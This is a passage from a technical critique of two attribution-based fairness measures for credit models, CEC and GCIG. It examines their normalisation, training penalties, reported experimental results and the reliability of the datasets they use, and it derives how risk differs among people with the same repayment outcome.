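Some people have much larger attributions than others. Popoola and Sheppard want to compare the pattern of the attributions and not their size, so they divide each person's list of attributions by its length:

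$$g=\frac{\mathrm{IG}(x;b)}{\|\mathrm{IG}(x;b)\|_2+\varepsilon}$$

The length is the square root of the sum of the squared attributions, and $\varepsilon=10^{-8}$ prevents division by zero. With $\tilde{g}$ for the match, the CEC score is half the distance between the two results:

$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CEC}}(x,\tilde{x})=\tfrac12\|g-\tilde{g}\|_2=\sin(\theta/2)$$

Here $\theta$ is the angle between the two lists of attributions, treated as vectors. The score is 0 if the vectors point the same way, 0.5 if they are 60 degrees apart, about 0.71 if they are 90 degrees apart, and 1 if they point in opposite directions. Averaging over the pairs gives a score for the whole model.

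Popoola and Sheppard combine this score with the model's decisions. They calculate the prediction flip rate, the share of pairs where the model approves one person and rejects the other, and sort the pairs into four regimes.

| Regime | Predictions | Reasoning | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Same | Same | Fully fair |
| B | Same | Different | Hidden procedural bias |
| C | Different | Same | Inconsistent outcome |
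| D | Different | Different | Unfair in both respects |

Regime B is the one that motivates the method, because measures that look only at decisions cannot detect it.

Sorting pairs this way requires a cut-off between "same" and "different" reasoning, because two people's attributions are almost never exactly parallel. Popoola and Sheppard do not give one in their definition of the score, list of metrics or description of the implementation. Without it, a reader cannot tell whether a pair with a score of 0.2 belongs in regime A or B, or how much a slightly different cut-off would change the share of people in regime B.

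An auditor could choose a cut-off by matching people within the same group. If repayers in group 0 typically score 0.3 against their closest neighbours in group 0, then a score of 0.3 against group 1 is not evidence of a group-dependent rule. Popoola and Sheppard's survey describes a related, earlier measure by Wang, Huang and Yao. It matches similar people across groups, without requiring the same label, and compares the two sets of attributions as distributions. A permutation test then estimates how often a difference that large would arise by chance.

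### Testing the score on a common rule

A simple test is to calculate the CEC score for a model known to treat everyone alike. The example uses two inputs with weights of 0.6 and 0.4, no constant, and a baseline of (0, 0). The model ignores group. The table compares two pairs of people, one pair close to the baseline and one further away. The two people differ by the same amounts in both pairs.

| | Pair near the baseline | Pair far from the baseline |
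|---|---|---|
| Inputs | (0.2, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) | (2.2, 0.9) and (2.1, 1.1) |
| Difference in inputs | (0.1, −0.2) | (0.1, −0.2) |
| Attributions | (0.12, −0.04) and (0.06, 0.04) | (1.32, 0.36) and (1.26, 0.44) |
| Distance between attributions | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Angle between attributions | 52° | 4° |
| CEC score | 0.44 | 0.03 |

The near pair scores more than ten times as high as the far pair, although the rule and the mismatch are the same. The model's own scores differ by only 0.02 within each pair.

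The near pair could easily end up in regime B. If the lender approves people whose estimated probability of repayment is above 82%, as in the earlier example, it rejects both people in the near pair and approves both in the far pair, so the predictions agree within each pair. With any CEC cut-off between 0.04 and 0.43, the far pair would count as fully fair and the near pair as a case of hidden bias.

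The difference comes from normalising. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) points out that integrated gradients gives more weight to people further from the baseline, so people close to it tend to have small attributions. Dividing these attributions by their small length enlarges them, along with any mismatch between two people.

A result in geometry makes this precise. For any two arrows $u$ and $v$ of non-zero length in ordinary Euclidean space,

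$$\left\|\frac{u}{\|u\|}-\frac{v}{\|v\|}\right\|\le\frac{2\|u-v\|}{\|u\|+\|v\|}$$

This is a version of the Dunkl–Williams inequality. Alonso and Martín (2026), in *Some results on the Dunkl–Williams constant*, explain that Dunkl and Williams proved it with a 4 in place of the 2 for every way of measuring length, and that Kirk and Smiley showed that the 2 is correct exactly when lengths come from an inner product, as Euclidean lengths do. Halving both sides gives a limit on the CEC score:

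$$\Delta_{\mathrm{CEC}}\le\frac{\|u-v\|}{\|u\|+\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the distance between the two people's attributions, and the denominator is the sum of the attributions' lengths. The score's upper limit is 0.10/0.20, or about 0.50, for the near pair and 0.10/2.70, or about 0.04, for the far pair. The actual scores are slightly lower.

Popoola and Sheppard recognise that a model that treats groups identically can still have a positive CEC score, because the two people have different inputs. They write that this residual is "bounded by match quality" and does not reflect discrimination. Before normalising, the bound holds for a linear rule if the matching covers all the inputs, because the distance between the attributions is at most the largest weight times the distance between the people. After normalising, the bound fails. If all the inputs in the near pair were ten times smaller,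 the two people would be ten times closer but would still score 0.44. A pair at (0.01, 0) and (−0.01, 0) would score 1, the maximum, because the two people are on opposite sides of the baseline. Under a common rule, some pairs can therefore get the maximum score however strict the limit on match distance.

How often this happens depends on the data. CEC uses the average of a cell as the baseline, so people who are typical of their group and label are most affected. When a model uses many inputs, few people are close to average on all of them, but their nearest matches are usually further away too. The risk is determined by the ratio of the mismatch to the distance from the baseline, which an auditor could report for each pair.

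Residual differences can also arise because the matching uses only the financial features, while the attributions cover every input. Suppose the model has a third input, with a weight of 0.3, that is not one of the financial features. Two people who both have the values (0.2, −0.1) on the first two inputs match perfectly. If their values on the third are 0.3 and −0.3, and its baseline is 0, their CEC score is 0.58. This can be useful when the third input is a proxy for group, such as a census tract, because the score then shows that the model relies on it. But an ordinary input that the auditor had left out would affect the score in the same way.

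If the matches were no better than random and the attributions were equally likely to point in any direction, the average score under a common rule would be about 0.64 with two inputs and would approach 0.71 as the number of inputs grew. Bad matches alone can therefore produce a high average score.

Normalising can also hide a real difference between rules. Suppose a lender has a separate formula for each group, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 for group 0 and 0.3 and 0.2 for group 1. An applicant from each group has inputs of (2, 1), and the baseline is again (0, 0). Their attributions are (1.2, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.2), which point in the same direction, so the CEC score is 0. But their model scores are 1.6 and 0.8, which correspond to estimated repayment probabilities of 83% and 69%. With the 82% cut-off, the lender approves the applicant from group 0 and rejects the one from group 1, yet the pair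 falls into regime C, which is supposed to indicate the "same reasoning".

Popoola and Sheppard prove that different weights will almost always produce a positive score, and they treat exact cancellation as a coincidence. Exactly proportional weights are unlikely in a trained model, but roughly proportional weights are more plausible and would produce a score close to zero. They could arise if a lender finds one group's files less reliable and gives less weight to everything in them. The score works better if a single model takes group as an input and halves the other weights for group 1. The match's attributions are then 0.9 and 0.3 for the other two inputs and −0.4 for group, and the CEC score rises to 0.20.

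An auditor could avoid some of these problems by dividing every attribution in a cell by the same number, such as the average length for that cell. The near and far pairs would then get equal scores, and the lender with halved weights would no longer get a score of zero. But people with extreme files would have more influence on the average, which normalising each person separately is meant to prevent.

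### Using the score in training

CEC can also change a model while it is learning. Training then minimises the sum of three losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{EO}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EO}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{CEC}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CEC}}$$

The first is the usual prediction loss, cross-entropy, which is large when the model gives a low probability to the recorded label. The second penalises violations of equalized odds:

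$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{EO}}=(\mathrm{TPR}_0-\mathrm{TPR}_1)^2+(\mathrm{FPR}_0-\mathrm{FPR}_1)^2$$

TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates in each group. Popoola and Sheppard calculate them from predicted probabilities instead of yes-or-no decisions, because training needs quantities that change smoothly. The third loss is the average squared CEC score over the $m$ people in a batch:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CEC}}=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Delta_{\mathrm{CEC}}(x_i,\tilde{x}_i)^2$$

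The two values of $\lambda$ control how much each fairness penalty counts, and Popoola and Sheppard set both to 1 by default. The baselines and matches stay fixed during training, but the attributions change with the model, so the program must recalculate them for every batch. With 32 steps for each integral, this could make training about 32 times slower. Popoola and Sheppard estimate that parallel processing reduces the slowdown to a factor of three to five.

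Squaring strengthens the baseline's effect. In the test above, the near pair contributes 0.193 to the sum and the far pair 0.0012, about 160 times less. Most of the pressure to change the model would come from the near pair, although neither pair involves unequal treatment.

The model can reduce this penalty by using fewer inputs. If the weight on the second input fell from 0.4 to 0.1, the near pair's CEC score would drop from 0.44 to 0.12. The model would still apply the same rule to every group, as it did before, so its treatment of the groups would not have improved. If the second input helps to predict repayment, the prediction loss will counteract this reduction in weight, and the result will depend on the balance between the two. A fall in the CEC score during training therefore does not by itself show that a model has become more even-handed.

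### GCIG: one person and two baselines

GCIG does not need any matching. It uses the same kind of cell averages as CEC, but explains each person against both groups' averages for that person's label:

$$\mathrm{IG}^{(0)}(x;y)=\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,0}),\qquad \mathrm{IG}^{(1)}(x;y)=\mathrm{IG}(x;b_{y,1})$$

A woman who repaid, for example, gets one set of attributions in comparison with the average woman who repaid and another in comparison with the average man who repaid. Popoola and Sheppard then normalise both sets and measure how much they vary:

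$$V(x;y)=\sqrt{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}_g\!\left[\widetilde{\mathrm{IG}}_j^{(g)}(x;y)\right]}$$

The tilde marks normalised attributions. When there are two groups and the variance is calculated by dividing by the number of groups, $V$ is half the distance between the two sets, so it has the same scale as the CEC score. Popoola and Sheppard interpret a high value as a sign of group-dependent reasoning.

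The linear model from the first section shows how GCIG differs from CEC. It gives income a weight of 0.04 and debt percentage a weight of −0.05. Suppose a repayer earns \$70,000 and spends 40% of it on debt. Repayers in each group spend an average of 30% of their income on debt, but their average income is \$50,000 in group 0 and \$65,000 in group 1.

| Baseline | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
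|---|---|---|
| Average repayer in group 0 | +0.8 | −0.5 |
| Average repayer in group 1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

This applicant's most notable feature is a high income when compared with group 0 and a high level of debt when compared with group 1. Both statements are true, and $V$ is 0.31, even though the model applies the same rule to everyone and there is only one applicant.

CEC changes the person and keeps the baseline fixed, while GCIG changes the baseline for the same person. In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard say that GCIG "tests sensitivity to group-level distributional context", not the effect of changing an individual's protected attribute. By Merrick and Taly's reasoning, the two explanations are answers to different questions about the applicant, so they can differ without being inconsistent. For a linear model, the difference between them before normalising is exactly the term labelled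 spurious in Theorem 1 of the CEC paper.

GCIG is mainly a training method. Popoola and Sheppard call the full procedure FairX, and its loss has the same structure as CEC's:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{ig}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GCIG}}+\lambda_{\mathrm{fair}}\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{fair}}$$

The GCIG loss is the average of $V$ among people with each label, added over the two labels. A small batch may contain only a few defaulters from one group, which would make their average unstable. FairX therefore updates each baseline gradually, by mixing the new batch's average with the previous baseline:

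$$b_{y,g}^{\text{new}}=(1-\gamma)\,b_{y,g}^{\text{old}}+\gamma\,\hat{b}_{y,g}$$

Here $\hat{b}_{y,g}$ is the average in the current batch, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly the baseline changes. Popoola and Sheppard typically use 8 or 16 steps for each integral and estimate that training takes roughly that many times longer than usual.

The GCIG paper defines the measure differently in its text and its algorithm. The text divides attributions by the square root of the sum of their squares and takes half the distance, while the algorithm divides them by the sum of their absolute values and takes the full distance. For the applicant above, the text's definition gives 0.31 and the algorithm gives 0.47. Comparing GCIG values between studies therefore requires knowing which version each study used.

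Explanation Difference (EDiff), a measure by Germino and colleagues, changes a person's group and leaves the rest of the file alone, which neither CEC nor GCIG does. As Popoola and Sheppard describe it, EDiff computes each person's attributions once with the protected attribute set to 0 and once with it set to 1, then adds up the average absolute changes. Because each person is compared only with themselves, no mismatch between two people can affect the result. But if the model does not take the attribute as an input, changing it leaves the score the same, and EDiff can miss a model that discriminates through proxies. To catch that, the auditor would have to change the proxies too, which requires knowing how they depend on group.

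## What experiments with the method have measured

Popoola and Sheppard tested CEC on four datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 bank loans. Adult contains 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, with a label for whether they earned more than \$50,000. HMDA contains mortgage applications from 2024 that US lenders reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The fourth dataset contains 10,000 synthetic applicants. The experiments compare men with women in German Credit and Adult, and White with non-White applicants in HMDA.

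The experiments compared the CEC penalty with six other methods by training small neural networks with each method on each dataset. One of the six was ordinary training without any fairness constraint. The other five try to equalise decisions between groups by altering the inputs, setting a separate cut-off for each group or adding constraints during training. The results are averages from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data is used to test a model trained on the rest.

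### CEC scores before and after training

The table compares the unconstrained network (first number) with the CEC-trained network (second number). Regime B contains pairs of people who get the same prediction for different reasons. AUC measures how well a model ranks people with the positive label above people with the negative label.

| Dataset | CEC score | Share in regime B | Equalized odds gap | AUC |
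|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 67.9% → 17.1% | 0.210 → 0.018 | 0.735 → 0.693 |
| Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 67.8% → 1.0% | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.907 → 0.876 |
| Synthetic | 0.293 → 0.275 | 38.9% → 30.0% | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.992 → 0.996 |
| HMDA | 0.360 → 0.159 | 50.7% → 1.0% | 0.006 → 0.008 | 0.998 → 0.995 |

The penalty lowers the score it targets. On German Credit, the average score fell from the equivalent of a 68-degree angle between two people's attributions to 24 degrees, and on Adult from 57 degrees to about 10. AUC dropped by 0.04 on German Credit and 0.03 on Adult. For comparison, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.783 on German Credit with a random forest, so even the network without the penalty was not especially accurate.

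The HMDA figures contain errors. Popoola and Sheppard give the CEC-trained model's score as 0.159 in their results table but 0.26 in their discussion. They say the improvement was smaller on HMDA than on the older datasets, and suggest that modern regulation had already removed the most overt bias. A fall to 0.26 would be a 28% reduction, but a fall to 0.159 is a 56% reduction, not far from the 63% on German Credit. Their table also gives this model an average AUC of 0.995 with a standard deviation of 0.078 across the five folds. That standard deviation is impossible with that average. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the standard deviation would be only about 0.01 even if one fold accounted for the whole shortfall.

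Popoola and Sheppard also count how often another method beats each model on all three of CEC score, equalized odds gap and F1. F1 combines precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, with recall, the share of actual positives that the model finds. No other method beat the CEC-trained model on all three measures in any of the 20 folds. But a model with the lowest CEC score in a fold can't be beaten on all three, however inaccurate it is. The CEC-trained model was the only one trained to lower that score, which they acknowledge gives it a structural advantage.

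F1 is a poor guide to how much the penalty worsens predictions on German Credit, because a model that approves everyone scores about as well as the trained networks. The dataset has 700 good loans and 300 bad ones, so approving everyone gives a precision of 0.7, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.824. The unconstrained network scored 0.826 and the CEC-trained one 0.815.

Popoola and Sheppard also trained a network with the CEC penalty but no equalized odds penalty, and its equalized odds gap was exactly zero. This was probably because the network approved everyone or nearly everyone. Its F1 was 0.8235, exactly what a model gets by approving everyone, and such a model always has an equalized odds gap of zero. They also report that a stronger CEC penalty pushed the model towards near-constant predictions. Popoola and Sheppard instead suggest that consistent reasoning naturally leads to equal outcomes,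 which is one of the paper's main claims.

The researchers also trained a network with only the equalized odds penalty. Its CEC score barely changed, from 0.578 to 0.570, which they take as evidence that equal outcomes do not produce consistent reasoning. But the equalized odds gap grew from 0.26 to 0.35 despite the penalty, so this run could not show what happens when the gap closes.

Some results for the comparison methods are also hard to explain. On the synthetic data, the post-processing method of Hardt and colleagues had a CEC score of 0.601, twice that of the unconstrained network, with 98.5% of people in regime B. Post-processing changes only the cut-offs for each group, not the scoring model, so the attributions for that model's scores should stay the same. The equalized odds gap also rose from 0.049 to 0.596, although the method is meant to reduce it. Popoola and Sheppard argue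 that methods like this one turn visible unfairness into hidden unfairness, but a different underlying network or a mistake in the implementation seems a more likely explanation for these results.

### GCIG and its relation to equalized odds

Popoola and Sheppard evaluated GCIG in a similar way, against the same six methods. They kept the German Credit and Adult datasets and added COMPAS and Bank Marketing. COMPAS covers criminal defendants in Broward County, Florida, with a label for whether they reoffended. Bank Marketing covers bank customers, with a label for whether they signed up for a deposit. This table compares the unconstrained network with FairX, which trains a model with the GCIG penalty.

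| Dataset | GCIG | Equalized odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
| Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |

FairX reduced GCIG by 65% to 82% with almost no change in F1. As with CEC, it was the only method trained to reduce the measure that the experiment used to judge it.

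A second experiment on COMPAS gives a much weaker result. Popoola and Sheppard trained networks with neither penalty, one penalty or both to separate the penalties' effects. GCIG was 0.030 with neither penalty and 0.023 with both, a reduction of about a quarter. In the main experiment, the network without fairness penalties had a GCIG of 0.193 on the same dataset, more than six times as high. Popoola and Sheppard do not explain the difference. If 0.030 is right, the explanations were more consistent without any penalty than after FairX training in the main experiment.

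Popoola and Sheppard then asked whether models with smaller equalized odds gaps also have more consistent explanations. Across 140 trained models (seven methods, four datasets and five folds), the correlation between the two measures was 0.244, so the equalized odds gap accounted for only about 6% of the variation in GCIG. The correlation was 0.383 on German Credit and 0.263 on Bank Marketing, but close to zero on Adult (−0.018) and slightly negative on COMPAS (−0.117). Popoola and Sheppard conclude that a model can satisfy equalized odds even if the explanations for its scores are inconsistent.

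The correlation on German Credit may come mostly from FairX, which was trained to reduce both measures. The correlation across the seven methods' average results on that dataset is 0.65, but it falls to 0.06 without FairX. Seven averages are too few for a precise estimate, but they give no evidence that closing the equalized odds gap by other means makes explanations more consistent.

Such a weak correlation is consistent with two interpretations. Equal decisions and equal reasoning may be separate kinds of fairness, as Popoola and Sheppard believe. Or GCIG may largely measure something unrelated to fairness, since it can be high even when the model applies the same rule to every group, if the groups' average inputs differ.

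Djoumessi and Berens found a similar mismatch between performance and explanations in their study of diabetic eye disease. Their model detected 77% of the diseased images from patients of Indian origin but only 54% of those from Caucasian patients. Yet the similarity score between a group's average attribution map and those of the other groups varied by only 0.03 across the five groups. Groups with higher AUC tended to have maps slightly less similar to those of the other groups (a rank correlation of −0.80 for one attribution method), but with only five groups this could easily be due to chance.

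The design of the study may also have made the groups look more alike. Djoumessi and Berens compared only correctly classified images, which left out the 46% of diseased images from Caucasian patients that the model missed. They did this to avoid mixing different kinds of failure, but one would most expect unequal treatment to appear in the missed images. Averaging also hides a lot of variation among individual maps. The similarity between individual maps and their own group's average was only 0.53 to 0.57, compared with about 0.9 between the groups' averages.

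### A high score without unequal rules

Popoola and Sheppard knew how each label in the synthetic data was generated. Each applicant has ten financial features, five proxies and five noise inputs. The financial features do not depend on group, while the proxies differ by half a standard deviation between groups. The label depends only on a weighted sum of the financial features plus random error. An accurate model therefore does not need to weigh any input differently for different groups.

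The unconstrained network was very accurate (AUC 0.992), but its CEC score was 0.293 and 39% of people fell into regime B. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this to moderate procedural bias they built into the data, but the process they describe does not use group or the proxies to set the labels. The network may have learned by chance to rely slightly on the proxies. Training against the CEC score should have corrected that, but it only reduced the score to 0.275 and the share in regime B to 30%. This suggests that most of the score would remain even without bias.

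The floor probably comes from imperfect matches, and a rough estimate supports this. Suppose the ten financial features are independent and normally distributed, each combination of label and group contains about 2,500 people, and the model gives every feature the same weight. A typical person is then about 3.2 standard deviations from the average, and the closest match in the other group is still about 1.7 standard deviations away, because few people are similar on all ten features. With the average as the baseline, the two people's attributions would differ by about 33 degrees, which gives a CEC score of about 0.28. A model that uses the same rule for both groups could therefore produce almost the whole score of 0.293.

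The floor should be higher in the other datasets, where the matching leaves out more of the inputs that matter. On German Credit, the matching uses seven of the 20 features. On Adult, it uses capital gains, capital losses, working hours and occupation, but not education or marital status, so matched people can still have very different educations. German Credit and Adult have the highest unconstrained scores. Popoola and Sheppard attribute this to historical discrimination against women, but poor matching would produce the same pattern. Their experiments do not include scores for pairs of people from the same group, which would help to separate the two explanations.

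### What the labels record

Both methods compare people with the same label, so the results depend on what that label means. Of the five real datasets in the two papers, only German Credit records whether people repaid a loan.

#### German Credit

The label records whether the borrower complied with the credit contract, according to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset. The loans date from 1973 to 1975. Popoola and Sheppard date the data to the 1990s, but that is when the dataset was donated to the public repository. The bank had approved every loan, so the data contain no rejected applicants.

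The bigger problem is that nobody can tell which borrowers were women, because the dataset combines sex and marital status in a single variable, and one code covers both single men and women who are or have been married. The original documentation wrongly described each code as covering only one sex, and many researchers have used the codes to determine borrowers' sex. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), a survey of data used in fairness research, advises treating any experiment that does this as "noisy at best". The CEC experiment used sex as the protected attribute, so the group it treated as women may have included many single men. Its scores still show that the penalty changes the attributions, but not how a model treats women.

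#### HMDA

HMDA data record what lenders decided. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's guide for lenders, *Reportable HMDA Data* (2024), lists actions such as making a loan, approving a loan that the applicant then declined, and denying an application. None of these actions shows whether a borrower later repaid. *Counterfactual Fairness in Mortgage Lending via Matching and Randomization* (2021) also notes that public data lack mortgage payments and credit scores. Lenders approved 89.8% of that study's 2019 home-purchase applications from non-Hispanic White applicants and 76.7% of those from African-American applicants.

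On this dataset, CEC therefore compares approved applicants with other approved applicants, and denied applicants with other denied ones. If lenders held one group to a higher standard, its approved applicants would tend to be safer than the other group's, but the method would still treat them as equally creditworthy.

The AUC of 0.998 is also suspicious. It means the network ranked an approved application above a denied one in 99.8% of pairs, without the credit scores that lenders rely on. I suspect the network had information from after the decision, but only the full list of inputs could confirm this.

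The public files contain several fields that could reveal the lender's decision. CFPB lists fields for the interest rate, the rate spread and total loan costs, which are often blank for denied applications. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026), an audit of language models as mortgage underwriters, uses another such field, the lender's stated reason for denial. *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022) removed every column that lenders fill in only at or after the decision, because such columns can reveal it. If the CEC experiment kept any of them, its attributions mostly describe how the network inferred the decision from those fields, and the 51% of people in regime B are little evidence of how a model would judge new applicants.

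#### Adult and COMPAS

The Adult dataset labels people by whether their income is above \$50,000, not by anything related to credit, so the comparison is between people on the same side of that line. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* calls the prediction task contrived and warns that measures of accuracy and fairness are very sensitive to the arbitrary threshold.

COMPAS records whether the police rearrested a defendant, not whether the defendant reoffended. If the police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, two people with the same behaviour can have different labels.

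The dataset also has a processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the journalists who compiled it dropped people with less than two years of follow-up if they had not been rearrested, but kept those who had. This left 998 extra recidivists in the data and raised the two-year recidivism rate from 36.2% to 45.1%, but the false positive and false negative rates hardly changed. Measures calculated within one outcome are fairly robust to an excess of people with that outcome, as long as the extra people resemble the rest. The same applies to German Credit, which deliberately over-represents bad loans.

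The F1 of 0.967 on COMPAS may be another sign of leaked information. The file has two similar columns, one for any rearrest during the study and one for a rearrest within two years. The documentation for the software package mlr3fairness describes a version with 6,172 people, the same number as in the GCIG experiment, in which either column can be the target. If a researcher predicts one column and forgets to remove the other from the inputs, the model can predict the target largely from that column.

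Barenstein counts 3,471 people with any rearrest in the two-year file, including 220 who were rearrested only after two years. A model that predicted rearrest within two years by copying the column for any rearrest would be right about 3,251 of its 3,471 positive predictions and would miss no one rearrested in that period. Its F1 score would be 0.967, the same as the reported figure. The match could be a coincidence, especially as this file has 7,214 people instead of 6,172. But five of the seven methods also had identical F1 scores and equalized odds gaps, as one would expect if a single column determined nearly every decision.

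### The missing comparison without outcomes

Neither of Popoola and Sheppard's papers includes a version of the method that ignores the repayment outcome. For CEC, this would mean matching each person with the most similar person in the other group, whatever their outcome, and for GCIG, using one average per group as the baseline. Without these runs, the experiments cannot show whether grouping people by outcome makes the comparison more accurate.

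The synthetic data could not have shown much benefit because their labels do not depend on group, so the method had no difference in base rates to remove. A better test would simulate groups with different default rates, apply a known common rule and a known group-dependent rule, and check which version of the method can distinguish the two rules.

*Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (Boddupalli, 2026) gives some idea of the differences that can remain between income groups among people with the same repayment outcome. It uses 1,344,936 loans from the US lending platform LendingClub, all either fully repaid or defaulted on. It compares recall, here the share of actual defaulters whom the model flags as risky, between borrowers who earned less than \$50,000 and those who earned more than \$100,000.

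| Inputs | Recall, low income | Recall, high income | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 72.84% | 55.98% | 16.86 |
| Without income | 68.84% | 61.35% | 7.49 |
| Without income or interest rate | 62.78% | 59.23% | 3.55 |

The second and third models never receive the borrower's income, so they apply the same formula to both groups, but they still miss more of the high-income defaulters. In SHAP attributions for the high-income defaulters whom the second model missed, their interest rates did the most to make them look safe, with almost four times the effect of the next input. High-income defaulters had a median rate of 14.49%, compared with 15.31% for low-income defaulters. When Boddupalli removed interest rates too, loan size and home ownership still partly revealed income, and a gap of 2.56 points remained in data not used in training.

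Boddupalli says the interest rates carry institutional bias into the model, but they may also reflect real differences in risk. The full model's predictions were about equally well calibrated in each income group, meaning that borrowers with the same predicted risk defaulted about equally often whatever their income. This suggests that many of the high-income defaulters had a low risk of default.

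## Why people with the same outcome can still differ in risk

Some borrowers with a 5% risk of default will default, and most with a 40% risk will repay. Even if every label is correct, two people with the same label may have had very different risks when they applied. A credit model's scores follow the risk implied by applicants' files.

*Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022), a study of bias on LinkedIn, treats a job candidate's outcome as a single random draw whose probability of success is the candidate's true qualification. The same model fits loans, where the label records whether the borrower repaid but not how likely they were to.

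### Average risk among repayers and defaulters

Suppose the average risk in a group is $\mu$ and the variance is $\sigma^2$, which measures how much risk differs from person to person. Someone with risk $R$ has a $1-R$ chance of ending up among the repayers, so the average risk among repayers gives each person that weight:

$$E[R\mid\text{repaid}]=\frac{E[R(1-R)]}{E[1-R]}=\frac{\mu-(\mu^2+\sigma^2)}{1-\mu}=\mu-\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\mu}$$

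The second step uses the fact that the average of $R^2$ is $\mu^2+\sigma^2$. For defaulters the weight is $R$ itself:

$$E[R\mid\text{defaulted}]=\frac{E[R^2]}{E[R]}=\mu+\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

Repayers are safer on average than their group as a whole, and defaulters are riskier, but the size of the difference depends on how much risk varies within the group. If everyone in a group has the same risk, who defaults is pure chance, and the repayers are no safer than anyone else. If the credit files predict outcomes perfectly, every risk is either 0 or 1. Repayers in both groups then have zero risk, so comparing only repayers removes the whole difference in risk between the groups. Real credit files fall between these two cases.

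Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people each. In group 0, half have a risk of 5% and half have a risk of 20%. In group 1, half have a risk of 10% and half have a risk of 40%. On average, 875 people in group 0 repay, 475 from the safer half and 400 from the riskier half. The average risk among those who repay is 11.9%, not far below the 12.5% for the whole group.

| People compared | Average risk, group 0 | Average risk, group 1 | Gap in risk (points) | Gap in log-odds score |
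|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.5% | 25.0% | 12.5 | 0.86 |
| Repayers | 11.9% | 22.0% | 10.1 | 0.75 |
| Defaulters | 17.0% | 34.0% | 17.0 | 0.93 |

Comparing only repayers removes less than a fifth of the gap in average risk between the groups, and comparing only defaulters widens it. Risk varies more in group 1, so the average risk of its defaulters is 9 points above the whole group's, compared with 4.5 points in group 0.

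The last column shows the effect on explanations. It is calculated for a lender whose score is the log-odds of repayment implied by each person's file. Attributions add up to the person's score minus the baseline's score, so if the auditor uses one baseline for everyone, the gap between the groups in total attributions equals the gap in scores. The lender applies the same rule to both groups and estimates everyone's risk correctly, yet group 0 gets more favourable attributions among both repayers and defaulters.

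### When defaults are rare

If only 2% of borrowers default, the repayers are 98% of the group, and leaving out the defaulters can hardly change its average. For any attribution, let $m_R$ be the average among repayers, $m_D$ the average among defaulters and $d$ the base rate. The average over everyone is $(1-d)m_R+d\,m_D$, so moving from everyone to repayers changes it by

$$d\,(m_R-m_D)$$

If income raises repayers' scores by an average of 1 point more than defaulters' scores, leaving out the defaulters raises the average attribution for income by only 0.02 points.

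The same arithmetic limits how much of a raw gap can come from base rates. If the groups' default rates are 2% and 4%, and repayers have the same average attributions in both groups, as do defaulters, the raw gap for income is also 0.02. A raw gap of 0.3 would have to come almost entirely from different inputs or different rules, and nearly all of it would remain in a comparison among repayers.

Comparing only people with the same outcome can barely change the gap between groups. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2023), which argues that enforcing popular fairness criteria can harm the groups they are meant to protect, gives an example from diabetes screening in the United States. In the paper's survey data, 11% of Asian Americans and 9% of White Americans have diabetes. Screening everyone whose estimated risk is at least 1.5% would cover 81%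 of Asian Americans and 69% of White Americans, a gap of 12 percentage points. Among people without diabetes, the figures are 79% and 67%, which is the same gap.

Defaulters are a more selected group than repayers, so limiting the comparison to defaulters can change the averages much more than limiting it to repayers. But when defaults are rare, there are few defaulters to compare, and the change can go in either direction.

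### Why an accurate common rule leaves a gap

Comparing people with the same outcome would be a clean test of a lender that predicts accurately if two conditions both held. The first is equal prediction: people with the same file have the same risk whatever their group, so an accurate lender can use the same rule for both groups. The second is equal inputs, the earlier condition that files have the same distribution in both groups among people with the same outcome. Using the same rule for both groups then produces no gap between them.

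If base rates differ and no file settles the outcome, the two conditions cannot both hold:

1. Take any file $x$ that some repayers and some defaulters have. Let $L(x)$ be its frequency among defaulters divided by its frequency among repayers.
2. Under equal inputs, $L(x)$ is the same number in both groups.
3. By Bayes' rule, the odds of default for a person in group $g$ with this file are

$$\frac{d_g}{1-d_g}\times L(x)$$

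4. The base rates $d_0$ and $d_1$ differ, so the first factor differs between the groups. Multiplying by the same positive number cannot make the odds equal, so people with the same file have different risks, and equal prediction fails.

Under equal inputs, then, an accurate lender needs a group-dependent rule, as in the earlier example with repayment rates of 90% and 70%.

If equal prediction holds instead, the inputs must differ between groups within at least one outcome. A model could in principle ignore the inputs that differ, so one more step is needed to show that the attributions differ too. Subtracting the formula for repayers from the one for defaulters gives

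$$s=\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu(1-\mu)}$$

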